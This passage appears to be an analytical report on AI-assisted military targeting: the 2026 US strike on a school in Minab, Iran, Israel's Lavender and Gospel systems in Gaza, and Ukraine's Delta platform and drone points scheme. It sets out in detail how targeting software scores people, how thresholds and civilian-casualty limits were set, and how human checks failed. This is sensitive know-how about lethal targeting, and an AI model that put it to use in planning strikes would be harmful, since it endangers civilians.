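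### The last checks before the strike

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which cut the time for finalising targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry described what followed to Bloomberg, in an account published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff loaded the Minab site, still labelled as a Guard facility, into Maven with the other candidates, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the operation's aims, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

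Re-checking old records was slower. Analysts began with mobile targets, such as aircraft and missile launchers, which posed the greatest danger to American forces, and they had not finished the fixed sites when the war began. CNN's sources also said that Pentagon leaders constantly pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly, according to 袁's (2026) summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Nobody updated the school's record, although an image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard.

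Planners therefore considered the site important enough to strike on the first day but not to re-check beforehand. Starting with the launchers made some sense because they move, but a strike on a building can wait because the building will still be there. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a good reason to hit an occupied headquarters early, but a much weaker reason to hit a building whose use nobody had confirmed for years.

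Central Command had two other ways of catching the error, one of which was to have the intelligence agencies vet the file. It reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

The other was a review by specialists in civilian harm. The Biden administration had built up teams of them after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. They help commanders confirm that targets are military, draw up no-strike lists and choose smaller weapons, according to Michigan Public (2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and the one at Central Command went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine,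 though the rules didn't require them. Commanders had also decided to leave the team out of planning.

It is uncertain whether a full team would have saved the school. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told AP that the no-strike list was already known to be out of date while he was there, and that the cuts then stopped work on updating it. A specialist who only consulted the list could therefore have missed the school, but one who mapped the neighbourhood from recent images would have had a good chance of finding it.

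Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 in the morning, and the school's staff telephoned parents to collect their children. A teacher who survived said that the first missile hit at about 11:16, while she was standing in the yard with her preschoolers, and the second less than a minute later, according to the casualty record of Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths. The officials cited by Bloomberg also count two missiles, while Iran's education ministry counts three. AP's analysis of satellite images found at least five damaged buildings in the compound but could not determine how many weapons hit the school.

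### Counting the dead

The published death tolls differ by dozens, partly because outside investigators could not reach the site and Iran had shut down the internet.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | No consistent figure |
| Iranian state media, as CNN quotes them in July | 182 | 168 |
| The prosecutor of Minab, 9 April | 156 | 120 |
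| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The figure of 182 is probably a mistake. State media first gave a death toll of 168, which the prosecutor later revised to 156. Somebody seems to have mistaken the first toll for the number of children and added 14 adults to it.

The Airwars count is the most reliable because its researchers identified all 157 people by name and grouped the children by age. None of the children was older than 13. The prosecutor's total is almost the same, though it includes an unborn child. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the journalist Banafsheh Zand expressed doubt about the reports, asking why local people spoke of 65 dead boys in a girls' school. The building held boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls.

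### Three accounts of the error

In the first weeks, many critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on 18 March, instead blamed people. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor that the school's site had probably been on a list analysts had compiled over decades. According to this account, AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. The account also held that people had overlooked changes in the images and public information about the school, an error AI would have been unlikely to make.

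On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had decided shortly before the war to bypass the target-development system's alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence, according to three sources. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike, as Cohen recalls in a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

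In September, Bloomberg reported that officials directly involved in the inquiry also blamed old intelligence and haste. The officials added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting the software to flag stale information or inconsistencies in a target's file. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from.

Semafor's sources were right that the error began with people. The entry was wrong before anyone loaded it into Maven, and officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. But the later reporting contradicts the claim that analysts missed the change, since one of them saw it in 2019. The claim that AI would have caught the error is speculation. According to the same article, reviewers who noticed an anomaly would have sent the site for a computer-vision check. If so, the software would have compared old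 and new images only after a person became suspicious.

CNN's account makes the commanders look worse because it implies they knew the file might be wrong. The alerts, though, concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. An officer who sees the same alert on hundreds of files cannot tell from it which file contains a mistake. That makes it easier to understand why commanders ignored the alerts, but it also increased the need to re-check the files.

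CNN's account is hard to reconcile fully with Bloomberg's. If alerts about old records were already in the system, it is unclear why staff needed Maven to provide them. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the databases but not on the Maven screens where staff worked. Or senior commanders may have seen and waived them, while their subordinates took the absence of a Maven alert as a sign that the file was sound. The published evidence fits either explanation. Connecting the two systems could fix much of the problem if the alerts failed to carry over, but would not have helped if commanders waived them.

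### Four possible causes

**Bad data** is the cause with the strongest evidence. All three accounts include it, and satellite images confirm that the building's use had changed. Military experts told Albergotti that staff take a target off the list if they identify it as a school, so without the wrong entry the strike would almost certainly not have happened. But bad data does not fully explain the strike, because later checks exist to find the errors that old target databases always contain. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

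Nobody has reported that Maven malfunctioned. The building was already on file with the wrong label, so Maven did not need to recognise it in an image. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It is unclear whether the language model Claude handled the file. Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

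A stronger argument is that the design lacked a useful check. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule it out, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. So the check was technically possible, and the school's file was not the only one with problems. Whether the tools would have caught this particular error depends on which sources they can read. A program that checks only for contradictions within a file will pass a consistent file that is ten years out of date. To find the school, it would have needed a recent image, the school's website or the analyst's remark from 2019.

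The main evidence of misplaced trust in Maven comes from Bloomberg's sources, who had direct knowledge of the inquiry and said that some staff expected the system to flag stale intelligence. They did not say how many staff expected this or whether any of them handled the Minab file. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, and that users often form their own understanding of what such software does, which can differ from the contract. If that happened at Central Command, the command and Palantir could each have thought that the other was checking the data.

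Misplaced trust also causes such errors without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the building, the New York Times reports. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff in 2026 made a similar assumption about a program.

The order for an overwhelming first day shortened preparation, and analysts started the war with unfinished files. But a rough calculation suggests that the shortage of time was partly a matter of priorities. If comparing a recent image with an old one and searching for the site online takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about three eight-hour days for 21 analysts. The two agencies that supply target data and satellite images have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's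 commands, according to The New York Times. The real job was larger, since planners consider more targets than they strike and some sites take much longer than half an hour, but it does not look impossible.

Lack of time also can't explain why reviewers who looked at the building in peacetime, from 2019 to 2025, left its entry unchanged. Maven had saved staff hours of work on the target lists. They could have used those hours to re-check records, but there is no published account of them doing so.

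The evidence suggests that bad data caused the error and that the decision to proceed with unverified records left it uncorrected. Trust in Maven probably made people less likely to object. A software fault in the ordinary sense is the least supported explanation.

### Why human approval did not catch it

Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in a strike like this one. How well they guard against error depends on whether they use different evidence. If five reviewers work from independent sources and each catches half of all bad files, only one bad file in 32 gets past all five. If they all read the same record and look for the same signs, the last four add nothing, and one bad file in two gets through.

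The Minab strike was closer to the second case. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Guard naval facility will conclude that it is a lawful target, which is correct if the description is accurate. A weapons specialist works out which missile will destroy a two-storey building. A crew that launches a Tomahawk from far away does not see what is at the coordinates. Each of them can do the job properly and still contribute to an attack on a school, because the building's identity was supposedly established years earlier.

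The approving officers needed evidence from outside the file. A recent image, vetting by the intelligence agencies and a civilian-harm review might have supplied some, but Central Command skipped each of these steps, left it unfinished or may never have ordered it. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders also had a clear sign that the file needed such evidence, so the approval failed at their level because they accepted the risk.

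Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also calls targeting a moribund career field that withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and says that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Officers who approve AI-assisted target lists need the skills to question them, and the military seems to have let those skills decline before it bought the software.

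### The UN finding and the unpublished report

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers Minab and a strike on the same day in Lamerd, where tungsten pellets killed 22 people at a sports complex and in a residential area, according to Hindustan Times. The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued similarly in March that American forces had to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, even if nobody meant to hit a school.

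The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that he did not think the United States had done it. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might be the cause, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. Officials usually reply that the United States does not target civilians, which does not address the charge that it failed to check the target.

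On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and explain it.

The military also did not order the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They suspect that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the embarrassment in 2025, when such an assessment contradicted Trump's claims about the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. A US official told Cohen that the outside investigation was meant to replace the assessment, and that the later delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. That may explain why the report is late,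 but not why Central Command restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, when commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid repeating the mistake.

Congress has pressed for the report without success. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon released the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In a July letter, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the target list for years after an analyst's warning. Most of the pressure has come from Democrats, but Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told AP that he expected a full report.

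By October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not appear before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In late November, the government had still not given an official cause, according to a 72news.ru (2026) summary of an article in The Atlantic. The Pentagon had also refused requests from senators of both parties to visit bases in the region.

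On 10 November the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to committee, effectively ending the effort to impeach him. The eight counts dealt mostly with the war in Iran and included the cuts to the office for reducing civilian harm, according to AP's *GOP House members quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to investigate the Pentagon, NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026) reports.

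Both the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill contain language meant to compel the report's release, which could make it public sooner. The House version would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion. But the 30 days need not begin as long as the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way.

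## Israel's Lavender and Gospel: scoring people and buildings in Gaza

Israel began bombing Gaza on 7 October 2023, hours after fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled the territory, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Two programs helped Israeli intelligence officers find targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers who used Lavender say they knew that part of its list was wrong and used it anyway, whereas the error in Minab came from one wrong record that nobody had corrected.

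Much of what outsiders know comes from two investigations that +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published with its partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), which covered Gospel, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six officers who had served in the war. The sources in both articles are anonymous, and the Israeli military rejects the articles' main claims.

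### How Gospel proposes a building

Israeli intelligence keeps intercepted calls, satellite images and other material in a single store that soldiers call "the pool". In December 2024 The Washington Post described Gospel as software that runs hundreds of predictive algorithms on such data and returns the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite images for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said this cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank, the military's store of targets prepared for attack.

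Gospel recommends clear military targets such as buried rockets, but also the homes of suspected members of Hamas and of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Senior commanders usually go into tunnels when a war begins, so those still at home are mostly junior.

The most disputed category is what the military calls "power targets", such as high-rises, banks and universities. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on press reports, lists them among the structures that Gospel identifies. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the military hits them to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. By the military's count, they made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days of the war. The air force's chief of staff said that all these attacks had a legitimate military target. That standard may be easy to meet, because a former intelligence official said that every building in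 Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can do so.

### How labelled examples become a score

The best technical evidence on Lavender is a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that used positive-unlabelled learning to find "new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

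Analysts begin with files on people they already consider members of an armed group, who serve as positive examples. Everyone else is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and unidentified members. An algorithm looks for features that are more common among the positive examples than in the rest of the population. In a book, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, gave the examples of being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. The program then scores everyone by how closely their features match those of the positive examples. According to the officers, almost every resident of Gaza gets a rating from 1 to 100.

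A rating of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance of membership. Turning such a comparison into a probability requires an assumption about the files. Let *c* be the share of all members who are on file. If those on file are a random sample of all members, then among people with any given set of features

P(member) = P(on file) / *c*.

Suppose the military has files on one member in five, and 10 per cent of the people with a certain pattern of calls are on file. Dividing 10 per cent by one fifth gives 50 per cent, so half the people with that pattern are members.

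The assumption probably fails in Gaza. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war. If most of the examples were commanders, the program learned commanders' phone habits, which may differ greatly from a new recruit's. The features can also lose their predictive value. By late November 2023, 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes, so a change of address was no longer unusual.

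Mislabelled training examples cause further errors. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A program trained on them will give high scores to other people who communicate like civil servants. Officers said Lavender also flagged militants' relatives, residents who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant once owned.

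### The threshold and the length of the list

Officers choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a possible target. B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 people but that the number changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar". On days when too few people scored high enough, officers lowered the threshold.

An invented example shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose that Gaza has 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are members of armed groups, and that the program marks 90 per cent of the members. Its accuracy then depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of the other 470,000 men it marks by mistake.

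| Members found | False-alarm rate | Members marked | Others marked | Length of list | Members as share of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 4,700 | 31,700 | 85% |
| 90% | 5% | 27,000 | 23,500 | 50,500 | 53% |
| 95% | 5% | 28,500 | 23,500 | 52,000 | 55% |

Because non-members outnumber members by almost 16 to 1, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means that nearly half the people on the list are not members.

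Lowering the threshold finds more members but also raises more false alarms. Moving from the first row to the last adds 20,300 men to the list, of whom only 1,500, or 7 per cent, are members. The people officers add on a slow day are therefore much more likely to be civilians than those already on the list.

The best-known figure on Lavender's accuracy is 90 per cent. The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers adopt the lists without further checks on each name. If 10 per cent of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people. But the figure applies only to the threshold in use at the time, and it depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation.

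When Lavender's list peaked at 37,000 people, its error rate may well have been higher than 10 per cent. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had marked every one of them, at least 7,000 of the people on the list, or 19 per cent, would not have been in Hamas. Those people could have been members of Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, published in August 2025, describes an intelligence database that names 47,653 operatives of the two groups. With that many members, an error rate of 10 per cent is possible.

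### Twenty seconds for each person

B. said he spent about 20 seconds checking that each person Lavender marked was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and that vetting a proposed target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. If half the soldiers were on duty at any time and did nothing but vet Lavender's list, the work would have taken this long:

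| Time per person | Total work | With 150 reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 10 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 51 days |

Spending an hour checking each person would have taken a lot of staff time but would have been feasible, especially since the military could begin strikes before finishing the list. Keeping the check short was a decision about how to use staff time. One officer defended it on those grounds, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that the army had to accept the machine's margin of error. B. added that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

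These officers say they knew the error rate and accepted it, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Training them to be more sceptical of the software would not have changed much.

One officer gave the figure of 20 seconds, and four gave the figure of 37,000. Later reporting supports the general picture but shows that practice varied. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that units verified targets differently. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units it was enough that Lavender listed him. The Washington Post's sources said that the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support a Lavender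 prediction was cut from two to one at the start of the war, and that some soldiers attacked with none.

### The military's own description

In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer account (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026), it describes Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research. The IDF says the analyst must examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says a person's presence in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for an attack, and that commanders must assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike and may not approve strikes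 by category.

Some of this agrees with what soldiers and officials have said. Sixteen of them told Kingsley that Israel had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. But a database can also hold scores. The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the speaker described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold, though that tool may have another name.

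The rest of the military's account describes what the rules require, while the officers described what their units did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly finds the two accounts at least partly compatible, because the dispute is about what happens after the system's initial output. The military told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. That safeguard looks weak if The Washington Post is right that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a London defence institute, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

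### From too few targets to too many

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force, making 100 to 200 strikes a day, ran out of targets of military value in Gaza after three weeks in the 2014 war and after ten days in the 2021 war. The military had set up a targeting directorate in 2019 to prevent such shortages. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the directorate's job was to fill the target bank before a war started.

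Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. At that rate, it would have produced 1,100 targets over the war's 11 days. An officer of Unit 8200 later said that data science had helped hit 450 targets in that war, or 30 per cent of the total. The rest of the new targets may have stayed in the target bank without being attacked. That would be consistent with a senior official's remark that the military could now generate targets faster than it attacked them.

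| Campaign or period | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 7 to 11 October 2023 | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| 12 October to 10 November 2023 | About 12,300 | 30 | 410 |
| 11 November to mid-December 2023, without the week of truce | About 7,000 | 27 | 260 |

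The last row uses the total of more than 22,000 targets in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

The rate was highest in the first five days, when the military was still using targets it had vetted before the war. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of this target bank within days. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that Gospel then refilled it, so the campaign could continue without a break. This fits the daily rates, since the programs did not push the bombing above its opening pace but could have kept it from collapsing in the third week, as it might have in 2014.

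Some officers said their superiors demanded more targets, although having more targets than bombs would have let the military strike only the most valuable ones, or those with the fewest civilians nearby. Five officers told Kingsley that the military encouraged many of them to propose a set number each day. One source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative to "Where's Daddy?", a tracking system that alerted officers when a marked person entered his home, because the number of attacks had fallen. Another officer said that if a strike fell through, they moved on, with "another 36,000 waiting".

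### Permitted deaths as a setting

Commanders also set a limit on how many civilians a strike may endanger. The Israeli military has four levels: none, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. Before the war, according to Kingsley, officers often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. Sometimes they could risk up to five, and rarely ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the high command made 20 the standard and let mid-ranking officers apply it to strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters.

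The number of civilians a strike was allowed to endanger rose with the target's rank. Two officers told +972 Magazine that the limit was 15 or 20 for a junior member. The magazine's sources also said that the military had several times accepted more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander, and four officers told Kingsley the same about a handful of Hamas leaders. Airwars estimates that one such attack, on Ibrahim Biari, killed at least 125 other people. On 8 October a further order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, equivalent to 25 strikes at the full limit of 20. The high command removed the daily limit two days later.

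The number of strikes on homes depends on both the limit on civilian deaths and Lavender's threshold. Officers may bomb a house with one suspected fighter and ten civilians under a limit of 20 but not under a limit of five, however high the man's score. B. said that attacks became very difficult when the limit briefly fell to five, because officers could not strike if the whole family was at home. Under the pre-war rules, a list of 37,000 names would have led to far fewer strikes on homes.

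The limit also applies to an estimate, which can be badly wrong. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents remained in each. Officers usually assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as the area around it. On 16 November 2023 the military struck a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 people had lived before the war. If a quarter of the neighbourhood had stayed, this method would have put four people inside, and even a limit of five would not have prevented the strike. But relatives had moved in, and there were 52 people in the house. At least 42 of them died, according to two surviving brothers.

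### Did the software or the orders matter more?

Critics of the software, including the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, argue that it made the bombing longer and heavier and that it builds in mistakes from the start. Woodcock and Rehak make this argument in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their paper on Lavender. Any workable threshold will mark some civilians, but how many of them die, and how many neighbours die with them, depends on what officers are allowed to do with the list.

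The timing suggests that the orders mattered more. The limit of 20 came on the first day, about two weeks before the military let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. Half the strikes in the first five days hit power targets, which can be chosen without scoring anyone. Pressure also came from the top. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile account of later +972 reporting, published by Turkey's state broadcaster TRT Haber, describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000.

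The bombing also slowed while the software was still in place. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024, according to Kingsley. Between those periods, the high command tightened the limits and began to save ammunition. One of +972's officers said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon. Others describe a list that kept growing for weeks, so it is uncertain how long the mass bombing lasted. On either account, many names were left on the list when the strikes declined.

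The order to attack every member of Hamas would have had little effect without a way to find tens of thousands of people whom Israel had not been tracking. Before the war, an officer had to cross-check the evidence on each person. Without Lavender and Gospel, the military could have bombed high-rises and used up its existing list of targets under the same permissive rules, but it would probably have struck far fewer family homes afterward. The software mainly affected how long the military could keep finding homes to strike, and the limit on civilian deaths had more effect on how many people each strike killed.

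The war in Gaza is a poor example for supporters of the technology, who argue that speed saves lives. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. But Israeli forces were still advancing into Gaza City in September 2025, almost two years after the war began. The intelligence database described by +972 Magazine recorded about 8,900 operatives as dead or probably dead by May 2025, or 19 per cent of those it named. The total death toll was then 53,000, which implies that about 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. Intelligence sources said the true number of dead militants was probably higher, because the database leaves out fighters nobody could identify. The military did not dispute the figures at first, but called them incorrect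 three weeks later.

The proportion of civilians among those killed did not fall after the mass use of Lavender's lists ended. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from ACLED, an organisation that tracks violence, on the offensive that began in March 2025. The figures cover everyone the Israeli military killed, so they are weak evidence about targeting software in particular.

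### Who has answered for the strikes

By the end of 2024, Kingsley knew of only two officers the military had dismissed over the air campaign. Both had overseen the April 2024 drone strikes that killed seven people in a convoy of the aid group World Central Kitchen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the military decided against a criminal investigation in August 2026. The military found no reasonable suspicion of a crime, though it accepted that its forces had mistaken people in the vehicles for armed Hamas operatives. Nobody has linked that error to Lavender.

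A strike that began with Lavender would be harder to trace to one person. One officer chose the threshold, another added the name to the tracking system, and a third listened for a man's voice. The IDF's rules make the operational commander responsible for the decision to strike. But the commander had no particular reason to ask where a name came from if the report they received did not show that it came from an algorithm.

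## Ukraine's Delta system and points for targets

Ukrainian troops use Delta software to share sightings of Russian forces and direct drones or artillery against them. They mostly look for soldiers and vehicles near the front line, which may be out of sight again within minutes, whereas many of the targets in Iran and Gaza were buildings. The government also gives drone units points for confirmed hits, with the number depending on the kind of target, and lets them exchange the points for equipment.

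In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka flew reconnaissance drones to help Ukrainian artillery against Russian-backed separatists. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) reports that the drones found targets, but the coordinates passed through a chain of radio calls, and the targets had often gone by the time the coordinates reached the guns. The group built Delta as a shared digital map. For years the army was reluctant to give up paper maps, and it began to use Delta widely only after the Russian invasion of 2022. By the summer of 2025, Delta was the standard system for the whole military.

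### From a sighting to a strike

Delta takes in drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and reports from troops. Its Vezha module displays the video. James Andreasen, an American Apache instructor, spent six months with the mission that supports Ukraine. His *Borrow What Works*, published by the Modern War Institute, describes an operator with thirty live feeds on one screen, chosen from a much larger pool. The Avengers program searches the connected feeds in the background, mainly for vehicles and equipment, and flashes an alert when it finds a probable one. The operator looks at the image, labels the object only as precisely as the picture allows ("howitzer", or just "car" or "unknown"), and adds it to the shared map.

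The map entry holds the coordinates, the time, the image and the handle of the person who reported it. Everyone with permission sees it at once. A drone crew can check whether the target is in range while an analyst refines the identification and a commander changes the priority. In the American process, as Andreasen describes it, the report goes up through several headquarters and an order comes back down. Ukraine leaves much of the authority to attack with the commander responsible for the area, so a local officer often gives the human approval. The record should also make errors easier to trace than in Gaza.

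Méheut and Konovalova watched a duty officer log the position of a Russian soldier running along a tree line. Within minutes, three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, and the officer sent the location and the video of the miss to two other units so they could try. Delta keeps a record of such attacks. Clicking on a howitzer shows when troops first saw it, which units have attacked it and how often, so the next crew is less likely to waste a drone on a wreck.

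A battalion chief of staff told the two reporters that the time from a reported sighting to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. This is one officer's estimate, but it implies that the process is four to seven times faster. Most of the time saved probably comes from cutting out radio calls. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers detects an object in about 2.2 seconds, which is roughly 1 per cent of the current total, so even instant recognition would barely shorten the process. Avengers is useful because it covers video that nobody has time to watch. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the ministry's detection system was processing more than 100,000 video streams a month in August 2026.

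The volume of targets has grown as well.

| What officials counted | Per day | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and equipment that Avengers detected | About 1,700 | September 2024 |
| Targets handled with Delta's support | Over 2,000 | August 2025 |
| Drone hits recorded in Delta | Over 6,600 | June 2026 |

The first figure comes from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, the second from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) and the third from Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026). The figures measure different things, and part of the rise reflects increased reporting, since more units are now rewarded for recording their hits. The June figure is about 19 times the daily average of the American campaign in Iran, but a Ukrainian hit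 may be on a single soldier or an antenna.

### The price list

The points scheme, called Army of Drones Bonus, began in August 2024. Units send videos of their strikes to an office in Kyiv, where experts check the time stamps and the damage. The cabinet agrees on the number of points for each target, and the government now keeps these values secret, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). DT Next's *Gamifying the war*, a reprint of a New York Times article from autumn 2025, gives the fullest list of the values that have become public. In May 2026 a Ukrainian officer told The Times of London how many points a soldier and a motorcycle were worth, according to Glavred's *У стилі Call of Duty*.

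| Result | Points | Last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier captured alive with a drone | 120 | Autumn 2025 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 70 | Autumn 2025 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | Autumn 2025 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 | Autumn 2025 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | Autumn 2025 |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 | Autumn 2025 |
| Soldier killed | 12 | May 2026 |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | May 2026 |
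| Motorcycle destroyed | 4 | May 2026 |

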